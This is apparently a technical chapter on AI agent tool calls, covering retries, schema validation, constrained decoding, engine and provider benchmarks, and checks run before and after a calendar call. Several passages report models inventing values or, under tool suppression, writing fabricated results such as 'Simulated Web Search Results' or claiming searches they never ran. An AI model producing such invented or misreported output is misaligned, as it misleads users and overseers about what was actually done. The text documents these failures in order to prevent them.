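Retries need a limit because some calls will never pass. On each retry, the same model is working from nearly the same conversation, so it may repeat its mistake. The agent that was looking for airflow measurements in a video, for example, kept sending invalid arguments to the same tool. The share of calls still wrong after two retries can therefore be well above the one in 8,000 expected if 5% of attempts failed independently. Each retry also requires another call to the model. A developer might allow two retries and then have the agent tell the user what went wrong.

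Retrying can even do harm when the agent lacks the information. If the user never gave a time, the message "Missing field: start" encourages the agent to supply one, and an invented 09:00 will pass validation just as a real time would. The agent should ask the user instead, and the error message can include that instruction. Retries also cannot fix an outdated schema. If the tool now expects `new_start` and the schema still requires `start`, the validator will reject every correct call.

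A developer can also use a validator to choose between several attempts. Models call tools less accurately when they have many to choose from, so in *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split the tools into small groups and had the model write a call for each group. A validator discarded calls with an unknown function name, unknown or missing arguments, or values of the wrong type. The model then received only the tools whose calls had passed and wrote its final call.

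When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had 20 tools to choose from, this method raised its average score on two benchmarks from 29.5% to 54.6%. The model scored 57.4% when it saw only the tools it needed, so the method recovered most of the points lost to the extra tools. The validator accounts for only part of the gain, because giving the model a shortlist from a simple keyword search had already raised the score to 45.3%.

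### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the software can pick. Before the model starts writing, a program called an engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid call. It then turns the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text and tracks its position in the grammar.

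JSON objects can contain other objects, so the automaton may have to track which braces are still open. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, describe a pushdown automaton, which does this with a stack, adding an entry when it enters a nested part and removing that entry when it leaves. A flat schema like that of `move_event` doesn't need the stack.

Suppose the calendar has returned two meetings, and the developer's software lists their identifiers in the schema as the only permitted values of `event_id`. The table shows what the model may write next at several points, assuming the engine fixes the field order and allows no optional spaces.

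| Arguments so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"event_id"` |
| `{"event_id":"` | `evt_302` or `evt_305` |
| `{"event_id":"evt_302"` | `,` |
| `{"event_id":"evt_302","start":"` | A digit |
| All three fields, complete | `}` |
| The closing brace | The end of the call |

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The engine updates the automaton with the text written so far.
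2. It works out which tokens may come next.
3. The model calculates the probability of every token.
4. The software sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
5. It chooses a token and adds it to the text.
6. The loop repeats until the software chooses the token that marks the end.

A token is permitted only if at least one complete, valid output can still follow it, and the end marker is permitted only when the text is already complete. Alpay and Senturk prove that every finished output therefore fits the grammar. The proof doesn't cover output that is cut off early, for example at the model's length limit. It also covers only the grammar, so the output fits the schema only if the engine has translated the schema into the grammar correctly.

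The engine has to test whole tokens because they don't match the parts of the grammar one to one. One token might contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the opening quotation mark of the next field. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, the engine has a lot to test at every step, and much of the engineering goes into making the tests fast.

### What blocking does to the probabilities

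Let *p*(*t*) be the probability the model gives to token *t*, and let *A* be the set of permitted tokens. Their total probability before blocking is called the feasible mass, α:

α = sum of *p*(*t*) over all *t* in *A*

Constrained decoding replaces *p* with a rescaled distribution *q*:

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / α if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how far this moves the model from its original prediction. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of *q*(*t*)/*p*(*t*) over the new distribution. That ratio is 1/α for every permitted token, so the average is simple:

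distortion = sum of *q*(*t*) × ln(*q*(*t*)/*p*(*t*)) = ln(1/α) = −ln α

Distortion is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. If every token the model might have written is permitted, α is 1 and the distortion is 0. Of all distributions that give forbidden tokens zero probability, *q* is the closest to *p* by this measure.

Suppose the calendar agent reaches the field `event_id` without knowing which Sam the user means, and assume for simplicity that each identifier is a single token. The model gives `evt_302` a probability of 0.05 and `evt_305` a probability of 0.03. The remaining 0.92 goes to words that begin a question, such as "Which Sam do you mean?" The schema forbids those words, so the feasible mass is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

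| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `evt_302` (Sam Patel) | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625 |
| `evt_305` (Sam Novak) | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375 |
| Start of a question | 0.92 | 0 |

The distortion is −ln 0.08 = 2.53 nats. The model would very probably have asked if it were unconstrained, but the constraint makes it write one of the two identifiers, and the resulting call looks as valid as any other.

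If the model had strongly favored making a call, it might have assigned probabilities of 0.60 and 0.36 to the identifiers and only 0.04 to a question. Blocking the question would again produce 0.625 and 0.375, but with a distortion of 0.04 nats. The finished calls are the same in both cases, so no validator could tell the cases apart. The feasible mass differs, at 0.08 in the earlier case and 0.96 in this one, but it is normally lost unless the software records it.

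This problem is most serious when the software requires the model to make a call. In many agents, the constraints apply only once the model starts a call, so it can still write to the user before then. If the agent has a tool for asking questions, the model can also call that, since the call is valid.

The total distortion is the sum of the distortions at each step, so three steps with feasible masses of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.08 give 0.69 + 0.11 + 2.53 = 3.33 nats. The total can be large even when the model didn't guess, because a model that would normally begin with "The answer is" gives little probability to an opening brace. In a small example by Reddy and colleagues, the feasible mass was close to zero for the first few tokens for this reason. They argue that forcing a model through such unlikely text can still affect the answer that follows.

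Constrained decoding also permits any token that can still lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to complete that output. Alpay and Senturk give the example of a task with two valid outputs, `a` and `ba`. The model begins with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. Both beginnings are permitted, so constrained decoding produces `ba` 40% of the time. Without constraints, the model would stop after an initial `a` only 10% of the time, and would follow an initial `b` with `a` only 1% of the time. If it wrote freely and a validator discarded the invalid outputs, `ba` would make up just 6% of the valid ones.

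Sampling freely and discarding invalid outputs therefore preserves the model's ranking of the valid ones, while constrained decoding can distort it. In this example, though, it would take about 16 attempts to get one valid output. The comparison also assumes that every attempt starts from the same prompt, but an agent that reads an error message before retrying has new information.

### How well engines handle real schemas

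Engines differ in how much of JSON Schema they support. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real use, including function definitions, configuration files and schemas from GitHub. They tested four open engines (Guidance, Llamacpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the services of OpenAI and Google. For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it and, if so, whether a single output passed an ordinary validator. The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas for which the output was valid.

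The table shows the results for function definitions, the collection most like an agent's tools, and for the hard GitHub schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields. The row without an engine shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, when it was only asked for the right format.

| Engine | Functions: accepted | Functions: compliance | Hard: accepted | Hard: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
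| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | 100% | under 1% | not reported |

For simple tools, the open engines were only slightly more reliable than the model on its own. On the hard schemas, Guidance, Llamacpp and XGrammar helped a lot, but the best of them produced valid output for only 41% of all the hard schemas. Outlines produced valid output for about 3%, compared with 13% for the model on its own. Some of these failures were timeouts, which explain most of Outlines' low compliance rate. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to write the output. OpenAI's and Google's services ran on different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they were clearly more cautious. They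 rejected most complex schemas and nearly always complied with those they accepted.

A second test shows why an engine that accepts a schema may still let through invalid output. The official test suite for JSON Schema contains examples of valid and invalid data for 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only three categories but allowed some invalid data in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and allowed invalid data in just one. A developer who uses an engine that ignores the rules it can't enforce still needs a validator afterwards. (The project behind Guidance also hosts the benchmark, which may have helped Guidance, although anyone can rerun the tests.)

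The low acceptance rates in the table are from early 2025 and are probably out of date, especially for OpenAI and Google, because the services have changed a great deal since. OpenAI once limited schemas to 100 fields and five levels of nesting, according to a post in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*. It now allows 5,000 fields and ten levels. Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that it had extended JSON Schema support to all its current Gemini models and added frequently requested features. dottxt, the company behind Outlines, states in *Supported JSON Schema Features* that it now supports most of the standard and rejects any schema with features it can't handle. Anthropic, which the benchmark didn't include, introduced constrained decoding later, beginning with a public beta for two of its models.

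### Constraining calls to web services

A valid call can still be incorrect. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested both validity and correctness in code that sends requests to web services. Each request needs an endpoint (an address plus a method such as GET or POST) and arguments in several places. This is more complicated than an ordinary tool call, so the results apply to agents only indirectly.

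The team wrote a program that translates a service's published specification into regular expressions, patterns that the model's output must match. Once the model has written the method, the patterns permit only addresses that support it, and once it has written the address, they permit only that endpoint's arguments. The team reports that small gaps in the patterns let models produce invalid calls. The patterns must not, for example, treat an escaped quotation mark as the end of a piece of text. The team wrote 125 test cases to check them.

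Researchers tested 24 open models on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Without constrained decoding, 31% of attempts used a nonexistent endpoint when the models had to choose one themselves, and 39% contained a nonexistent argument when the endpoint was supplied. Constrained decoding reduced both figures to zero.

Constrained decoding also made more of the code correct. The average share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28% when the model had to choose the endpoint, and from 26% to 57% when it was given the endpoint. The constrained and unconstrained averages cover different sets of models, because they exclude any model whose code never ran, and several models produced code that ran only with the constraints. When the model had to choose the endpoint, nearly three-quarters of the constrained requests were still wrong, although none used a nonexistent endpoint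 or argument.

The constraints also made some results worse. Among models that could produce working code, the share of code that ran fell from 92% to 81% in the harder setting. On a smaller set of 28 tasks from real projects, six of 23 models gave fewer correct answers with constraints than without.

Giving the models excerpts from the service's documentation helped them choose the right endpoint and raised the average share of correct requests in the harder setting to 22%. But many models then added unnecessary arguments from the documentation, such as an Asana option that formats replies for human readers. The constraints permit that option because it is valid. Combining documentation and constraints produced the best individual result in the harder setting, 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, although some models did worse with both than with constraints alone.

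### What providers guarantee

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode, which developers turn on for each tool by setting `strict: true`. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers. Strict mode makes the model write `2`, where it might otherwise write `"two"` or `"2"`. Anthropic guarantees that the tool's name exists and that the arguments fit the schema. OpenAI's help page guarantees that the arguments fit the schema for supported models and request configurations. Google's *Structured output* likewise describes Gemini's output as adhering to a supplied schema.

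In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI reported that one of its models followed complex schemas in 100% of tests with Structured Outputs, while an older model without the feature did so in less than 40%. Part of the difference came from training the newer model to understand schemas better.

These guarantees cover only part of JSON Schema. The next table compares the features listed in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guides.

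| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and dates | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of permitted values | Yes, up to 1,000 values in a schema | Yes, but capitalization may differ |
| Smallest and largest number | Yes | No |
| Length of a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | Only as required fields that may be empty (`null`) | Yes, up to 24 per request |
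| Fields the schema doesn't list | Never | Never |

OpenAI and Anthropic both support timestamps in strict mode, so neither would let the calendar agent write "next Tuesday" in the `start` field. The calendar tool in Anthropic's tutorial rejects events with more than ten attendees. A developer could include that limit in a strict schema for OpenAI's models, but would need separate code to check it for Anthropic's.

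OpenAI's rule that every field is required can lead a model to invent values. If a field can't be empty, the model has to fill it even when the user has given no value, so it may make up a time for a meeting. OpenAI warns that a model may also make up values if the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases.

Both companies also say that output may not fit the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. Anthropic's models may also return a value from a list with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3", without an error message. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare such values, although it also promises that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry tool calls. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer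 forum reported that background requests ignored a strict schema, but this is unconfirmed.

Large schemas can also exceed provider limits. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. Each optional field roughly doubles the size of part of the compiled grammar, so a developer with many tools may have to reserve strict mode for the most important ones.

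### Choosing between them

| | Schema validation | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No call that breaks a checked rule will run, but the model may never write a valid one | Every finished call follows the rules the engine enforces |
| Rules it can enforce | Anything code can test, such as whether a date is in the future | Only what the engine's grammar can express |
| Speed | The check is almost instant, but each failure costs another model call | The engine compiles each new schema and does extra work at every token |
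| Access to the model | Needs only the finished call | Needs control over how the model chooses tokens |

Constrained decoding can be slower or faster than unconstrained decoding, depending on the engine. In tests by Geng and colleagues on function definitions, a model took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with Llamacpp or Outlines and only 6 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by inserting text without running the model when the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field name. Outlines needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a typical schema, while Guidance needed almost no time. The unoptimised prototype by Maninger and colleagues slowed a model from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10.

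Compilation matters more when the schema keeps changing. Listing the calendar's current identifiers in the schema prevents the agent from inventing one, but the list changes with every lookup. Anthropic stores a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use and has to compile it again if anything but a name or description changes. The developer could instead accept any text as the identifier and have a validator look it up, which requires a retry only when the agent gives a wrong identifier.

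Validation works with any model, but constrained decoding requires that the developer run the model or that the provider offer the feature, so Maninger and colleagues could not apply their constraints to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they supplied the endpoint, the open model Code Llama 70B got 72% of the requests right with constraints, while GPT-4o got 59% right without them.

Many developers will want both schema validation and constrained decoding. For structured answers, Anthropic's programming libraries remove the schema rules that constrained decoding can't enforce and add them to the field descriptions, where the model can read them. Some of the libraries' helper functions then validate the finished answer against the original schema, including the removed rules.

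## What can still go wrong when the output fits the schema?

A valid tool call can still be wrong in several ways. The agent may pick the wrong tool, such as creating a second meeting when the user wanted to move the first. It may pick the right tool but enter a wrong value, such as Tuesday 15 December when the user meant 8 December. It may leave out an optional argument that mattered, such as the one that makes the calendar notify Sam. It may make a call when none was needed, such as moving the meeting when the user only asked whether Sam was free on Tuesday.

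Enforcing the schema blocks malformed text, but it may also block a refusal or a call the agent needs to make.

### Valid calls with the wrong content

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured separately whether calls were valid and whether they were correct. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark in which a program compares each call with the expected function and arguments without running the call. In a second set of questions, none of the available functions applied, so the right response was to make no call.

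| Model | Valid calls, without and with schema | Correct calls, without and with schema | Made no call when none applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 55.5%, 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 54.5%, 54.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5%, 100% | 52.0%, 57.5% | 91.5% |

Constraining Llama and Mistral to the schema did not raise their accuracy. Their calls were already valid, but nearly half were still wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct calls by 5.5. Verma thinks the gain in correct calls probably came from calls that were already right in substance but malformed, although the published results don't show what happened to individual calls.

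Mistral called a function in more than half of the cases where none applied, and Llama did so in about a fifth, although the two models scored almost equally on correct calls. The samples were small, with 40 questions of each type in each of five runs.

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, report a similar pattern for diffusion language models. These models fill in many positions of a text at once, so the usual method of blocking one token at a time doesn't work, and Dang and Ermon developed one that does. On one part of BFCL, their method raised Dream-7B's share of valid calls from 86.7% to 100% and its share of correct calls from 63.9% to 71.5%. When the calls had to be in Python format, valid calls rose from 36.0% to 100% and correct calls from 22.4% to 69.7%. The method helped far more with Python,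 where the format was the main obstacle, but about 30% of the calls in each format were still wrong even though all of them were valid.

Dang and Ermon give three examples of valid calls that the benchmark marked wrong:

- A user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park, "which locates at Mariposa, CA". The model gave the location as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA", while the expected answer was "Mariposa, CA".
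- A user asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode. The model also set the fan to high and the temperature to 24 degrees. The expected call had a medium fan speed and no temperature.
- A user asked how much sales tax applied to a $59.99 purchase in San Francisco. The model filled in the amount and the state but omitted the county and the city, which were optional.

The first may not be a real error, since a weather service might well understand the longer location. Some of the remaining 30% is therefore probably due to strict scoring. The second resembles the invented 09:00 meeting time, because the model chose settings the user hadn't mentioned. In the third, the tax calculator would probably leave out local taxes. Making the county and city required would fix this request, but required fields can also lead the model to invent values.

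A schema that lists the permitted tool names prevents an agent from inventing a tool, but the agent can still choose the wrong one from the list. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventing a tool from confusing two similar tools (sending a text message when the user wanted an email) and from picking an unrelated one (creating an account when the user wanted to delete one).

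Better tool names can help a model choose the right tool. Lee and colleagues had each model suggest names for a tool from its description, then renamed the tool to the kind of name the model suggested most consistently. For example, `Figlet`, which turns text into decorative lettering, became `ascii_converter`. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new names reduced invented tools by 80%, confusion between similar tools by 24% and unrelated choices by 19%.

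Larger models make such mistakes too. When several tools had overlapping functions and kept their original names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right one in 75.6% of cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 79.6%. Both models date from 2025.

### Choosing from a list of permitted tools

Lee and colleagues also tested restricting the decoder to the names of available tools and a few special words such as "None". They used RoTBench, which tests whether a model picks the right tool, and the reliability questions in MetaTool, which test whether it declines when no tool is suitable.

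| Model | Right tool, free | Right tool, restricted | Declined correctly, free | Declined correctly, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 65.7% | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 64.8% | 53.5% | 66.2% |

The restriction helped all four models choose the right tool, but Qwen2.5-3B became much worse at declining when no tool fit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a list of tool names makes a model more likely to pick one, even when "None" is on the list. That can't be a general rule, since both Llama models declined correctly more often with the restriction. A model could also choose the right tool and still use it incorrectly. With the restriction, Qwen2.5-3B identified the right parameters in only 16.2% of the RoTBench questions.

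The group tried its renaming method on larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, but tested the restriction only on these four.

A study of even smaller models helps explain the mixed results. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, points out that a list of permitted answers changes two things at once. It limits what the model may write, and it ends the answer as soon as the model has written one of the options. To separate the two effects, Lee gave the same prompt to each model under three conditions:

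1. In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens, which left room for an explanation.
2. In the short condition, it could write anything, but the software stopped it at the end of the first line.
3. In the constrained condition, it had to write one of ten tool names or "None" on that line.

Lee tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 200 requests from MetaTool, in English and in Korean translation. Lee presented each request twice, once with a suitable tool among the ten and once with ten unsuitable ones. The table shows how often the models correctly declined when no tool was suitable.

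| Model and language | Free | Short | Constrained | Change from free to constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 points |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 |

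The largest loss was 29.5 points, for the smallest model in English. In Korean, the same model's total change was near zero because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Stopping the answer after one line lowered the score by 20 points, and the list of permitted answers raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the free and constrained conditions would not have shown either change.

Lee then looked at the 698 answers that were wrong in the short condition and became correct refusals in the constrained one. In 545 of these cases, the short answer contained no readable decision. The other 153 short answers were readable but wrong, and none was a correct refusal that the scoring rules had rejected. Most of the 698 answers therefore became correct because the model had to write one of eleven readable options and wrote "None". This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model became better at recognising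 when no tool was suitable.

The constraint also introduced errors. The published percentages imply that about 1,180 correct refusals in the short condition became wrong under the constraint, more than the 698 it repaired.

When a suitable tool was available, the constraint improved every model's choice of tool in both languages, by 10 to 63 points over free answers. The two smaller models also became more likely to name a tool in general, doing so 17 to 24 points more often when none was suitable. The 4B model improved instead because the constraint made it name exactly one tool, whereas its free answers often named several, which counted as wrong.

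These numbers may not carry over to ordinary agents. Lee had the models continue raw text, whereas most agents use a chat format that marks who is speaking. In a separate test with the chat format, the smallest model's share of unreadable answers in English fell from 48.5% to 1.8%, so a constraint would have far fewer to repair. The list would also have blocked more of what the model was likely to write first, since the typical feasible mass was at most 0.05, compared with 0.29 for raw text. The loss of correct refusals could therefore be larger in a chat, but Lee didn't test the constraint in that format.

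In English, the loss was smallest for the largest model, but that model still had only 4 billion parameters. Without a constraint, larger models also call unsuitable tools. On MetaTool's reliability questions, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini declined correctly in 76.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 84.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 89.2%. These studies did not test whether a list of permitted names would make the larger models better or worse at declining. The question matters less for agents that apply constraints only after the model has started a call.

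Studies also disagree about how much format constraints reduce accuracy more generally. Lee cites *The Format Tax* (2026), in which asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Verma found nearly the opposite in three models. Asking for a format changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 points (Qwen3-8B) and 25.3 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Because models of similar size can differ this much, an average from other models is a poor guide, and developers have to test the model they plan to use.

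### When the format of the answer blocks the tools

Besides constraining tool calls, many developers want the agent's final answer in a fixed format so that another program can read it. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a business agent that stopped calling tools altogether when its developers turned on a schema for the final answer. They call this tool suppression.

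They tested seven models on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. With tools available and no schema for the answer, every model called a tool in every run. With both tools and a schema, six of the models never called a tool. These six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had between 20 billion and 397 billion parameters. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, was unaffected. Each model had only five runs per condition, but a change from 100% to 0% in six models is unlikely to be chance.

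Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang compiles the answer's schema into a grammar and applies it from the first token. The answer must be a JSON object, so the first character has to be an opening brace. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket. The grammar blocks that character, however high a probability the model assigns it, so the model can't begin a call.

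Suppose the calendar agent has to finish with a report containing a true-or-false field, `moved`. If the report's grammar applies from the start, the agent can't call `move_event` but still has to fill in the field. It may write `true`, and the report will pass validation even though the meeting hasn't moved.

To fill the gap, some models in the study returned empty lists, and one wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field meant for information about a buyer. Some set the `need_search` field to true but ran no search, and others wrote fluent answers with no evidence. A made-up company profile can be harder to notice than an empty list because it may look like the result of real research.

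The problem persisted when the model was told to use tools, when an interface setting required a tool call, and after fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples. The fine-tuning result fits the explanation, because training changes token probabilities and the software blocks the forbidden tokens afterwards. Even a schema with one to three fields had the same effect.

Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize the schema over tool use. Their experiment can't test this, because a model couldn't have called a tool even if it had prioritized doing so. The traced explanation is specific to Qwen's tag and to SGLang. The same failure occurred in vLLM, another such program, and in models from other families, but Li and colleagues didn't trace those cases in the same detail.

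Their fix is to run the model in two passes. In the first, tools are available and no schema applies, so the agent can collect what it needs. In the second, the software turns the tools off, gives the model the results and applies the schema. In the business agent, this raised the share of runs that both used tools and produced a valid answer from 0% to 100%, with five to eight tool calls in each session. It requires an extra call to the model, which must reread the request and all the results. A grammar that permits either a tool call or a final answer at each turn should also work, but they didn't test one.

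Tool suppression is a fault in the surrounding software, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily avoid it. Developers can look for it by testing tools and answer schemas together, since in this study each worked when tested alone.

### What checks beyond the schema can catch

Software can detect some of these errors by checking what a call would do or has done. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, compared four such levels of checking on 150 electronic circuits that GPT-4o-mini designed from written requests. A circuit design, like a tool call, can be well formed and still do the wrong thing, though the paper isn't about agents. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for the calendar agent.

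| Level | What it checks in a circuit | Circuits that passed | What it would check in the calendar call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The format is right and every part is of a known type | 98.0% | All fields are present and well formed |
| Structure | There is a ground connection, nothing is left unconnected and no power source is shorted | 82.7% | The meeting exists, `end` is after `start` and the new time is free |
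| Execution | A simulator can run the circuit | 88.7% | The calendar accepts the call |
| Contents | The circuit has the parts the task specified | 74.0% | The saved meeting has the right person, day, time and length |

A level does not always catch everything the level above it catches. More circuits passed the execution check than the structure check, and sixteen that failed the structure check still ran in the simulator without an error or warning. Twelve of these had exactly the right parts but one unconnected terminal.

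For example, if two equal resistors divide a 5-volt supply, the voltage at the point between them should be 2.50 volts. If the far end of the second resistor isn't connected to ground, no current flows and the voltage is 5.00. A circuit simulator calculates this correctly and reports no problem, because it has no information about which circuit the designer wanted. Similarly, a calendar that allows overlapping meetings will accept a clash.

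Another seven circuits passed the structure check but failed in the simulator. The structure check counts the connections at each point, so it accepts a point between two capacitors. But a steady current can't pass through a capacitor, so the simulator couldn't solve the circuit. Similarly, a calendar might reject a move to a free hour because the agent lacks permission to edit the meeting. Ten circuits failed both checks, and 117 passed both.

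The schema check caught only three replies. One was in Spanish prose, and the other two used a relay and a Zener diode, which weren't among the 38 permitted types. Constrained decoding would have prevented all three, but the model would then have had to replace the relay with another part. Hedayati Pirouzan's system is designed not to substitute a switch, because the circuit would run but wouldn't be the one the user requested.

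Fixing the errors found by one check may do little to help the output pass the others. For 45 of the circuits, the system sent the problems found by the structure check back to the model for repair. The share that passed the structure check rose from 40.0% to 84.4%, the share that ran rose from 77.8% to 91.1%, and the share with the right parts rose only from 66.7% to 71.1%. In one case, the model added a resistor to fix a loose connection, and the simulator then rejected a circuit it had previously run. An agent that corrects a rejected call should therefore repeat all the checks, including those the call had already passed.

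How much a check helps also depends on the model. All the circuits from a stronger model, muse-spark-1.2-contributor, passed the first two levels, 99.3% ran, and 95.3% had the right parts. None had the loose connections that the simulator had missed. But the structure check still accepted the same faulty capacitor circuit, because the mistake is in the check.

### Checking the calendar call before and after it runs

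Suppose the user has confirmed that the agent should move Sam Patel's one-hour meeting to 10:00 on Tuesday 8 December. Before the call runs, ordinary code can apply rules that the schema leaves out:

```python
event = calendar.get("evt_302")
assert event.version == version_seen_by_agent
assert end > start
assert end - start == event.end - event.start
assert calendar.is_free(start, end, ignore="evt_302")
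```

The third and fourth lines link fields. JSON Schema can require both `start` and `end` to be timestamps, but its standard rules can't compare them, so a meeting that ends before it begins would pass validation. The fourth line also catches a one-hour meeting that the agent accidentally shortened to 30 minutes. This rule shouldn't apply if the user asked for a shorter meeting.

The other checks are preconditions, which must hold in the calendar before the action. The first line fails if the meeting doesn't exist, and the second checks that nobody has changed it since the agent looked it up. The last line checks that the new time is free. It ignores the meeting's current slot, which would otherwise cause a false alarm when the agent moved the meeting by only half an hour.

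The result of a precondition check can be out of date within seconds. If a colleague books 10:00 after the check but before the move, the agent will create a clash even though every check passed. It is safest for the calendar to check the conditions and move the meeting in a single operation. If it can't, the software should run the checks on fresh data immediately before the call.

A trial run goes further by showing what the call would change, without saving anything. It might reveal that the meeting belongs to a weekly series and that the call would move the whole series, or that the calendar would email twelve people. A user needs the same information in a preview. Not every tool offers a trial run, and a run on a copy of the data can mislead if the copy differs from the real data. As with the circuit simulator, a trial that finishes without an error shows only that the call can run,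 so someone still has to compare the result with what the user asked for.

After the call, the software can read the meeting back from the calendar. This catches problems that no earlier check could detect, such as a tool that ignored a field or code that shifted the time by an hour. It also shows whether a request that timed out went through, so that the agent doesn't report a false success or create the same meeting twice.

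The saved meeting should match both the plan and the call. If the agent planned the right day but wrote a timestamp a day too early, as in the search for dates in 1994, the saved meeting would match the call but still be on the wrong day. A meeting that matches the call but not the plan is probably the result of a tool-call error, while one that differs from the call was probably affected by the software, the tool or a change by someone else.

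Reading back the result can't undo an email or a payment, so such actions need checks beforehand. It also can't reveal a mistake in the plan itself. Hedayati Pirouzan could check a circuit's contents because the benchmark listed the expected parts in advance. The calendar agent has no such list unless the user's confirmation provides one.

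## Why does a model miss errors in its own reasoning?

Suppose the calendar agent is moving Sam Patel's one-hour meeting to Tuesday 8 December and looks up that day. The calendar returns one meeting, from `2026-12-08T09:00:00Z` to `2026-12-08T10:00:00Z`. The `Z` stands for universal time, which is an hour behind the user's clock, so that meeting runs from 10:00 to 11:00 local time. The agent overlooks the `Z`, reads the times as local and concludes that 10:00 is free.

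Nothing that follows looks wrong. The agent's explanation reads well, its call fits the schema, and the calendar accepts the move because it allows overlapping meetings. The agent then books a room for 10:00 and emails Sam Patel to confirm the time. Both actions make sense if 10:00 is free, which the agent now treats as a fact.

Before reporting back, the agent may review its work and write, "The other meeting ends at 10:00 and Sam's starts at 10:00, so they don't overlap." The comparison is correct, but it uses the misread time. The calendar's availability check would have found the clash because it converts both times to the same time zone.

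### The argument against self-review

There are three reasons to expect a model's review of its own reasoning to be weak. The same model does the writing and the reviewing, with the same knowledge and tendencies, so if it tends to overlook a `Z`, it will probably do so again. Its input also includes its earlier text, and models learn to continue text in ways that fit what came before. Finally, the review uses the same request and tool results, so it has no new information.

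The three premises, if true, give a reason to expect that a review will often fail, but it could still succeed, just as a person can find a slip by reading a page twice. Researchers test this by having a model revise its answer without outside feedback, which they call intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvements that depend on a search, a program's output or another model don't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

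### What happens when nothing new enters

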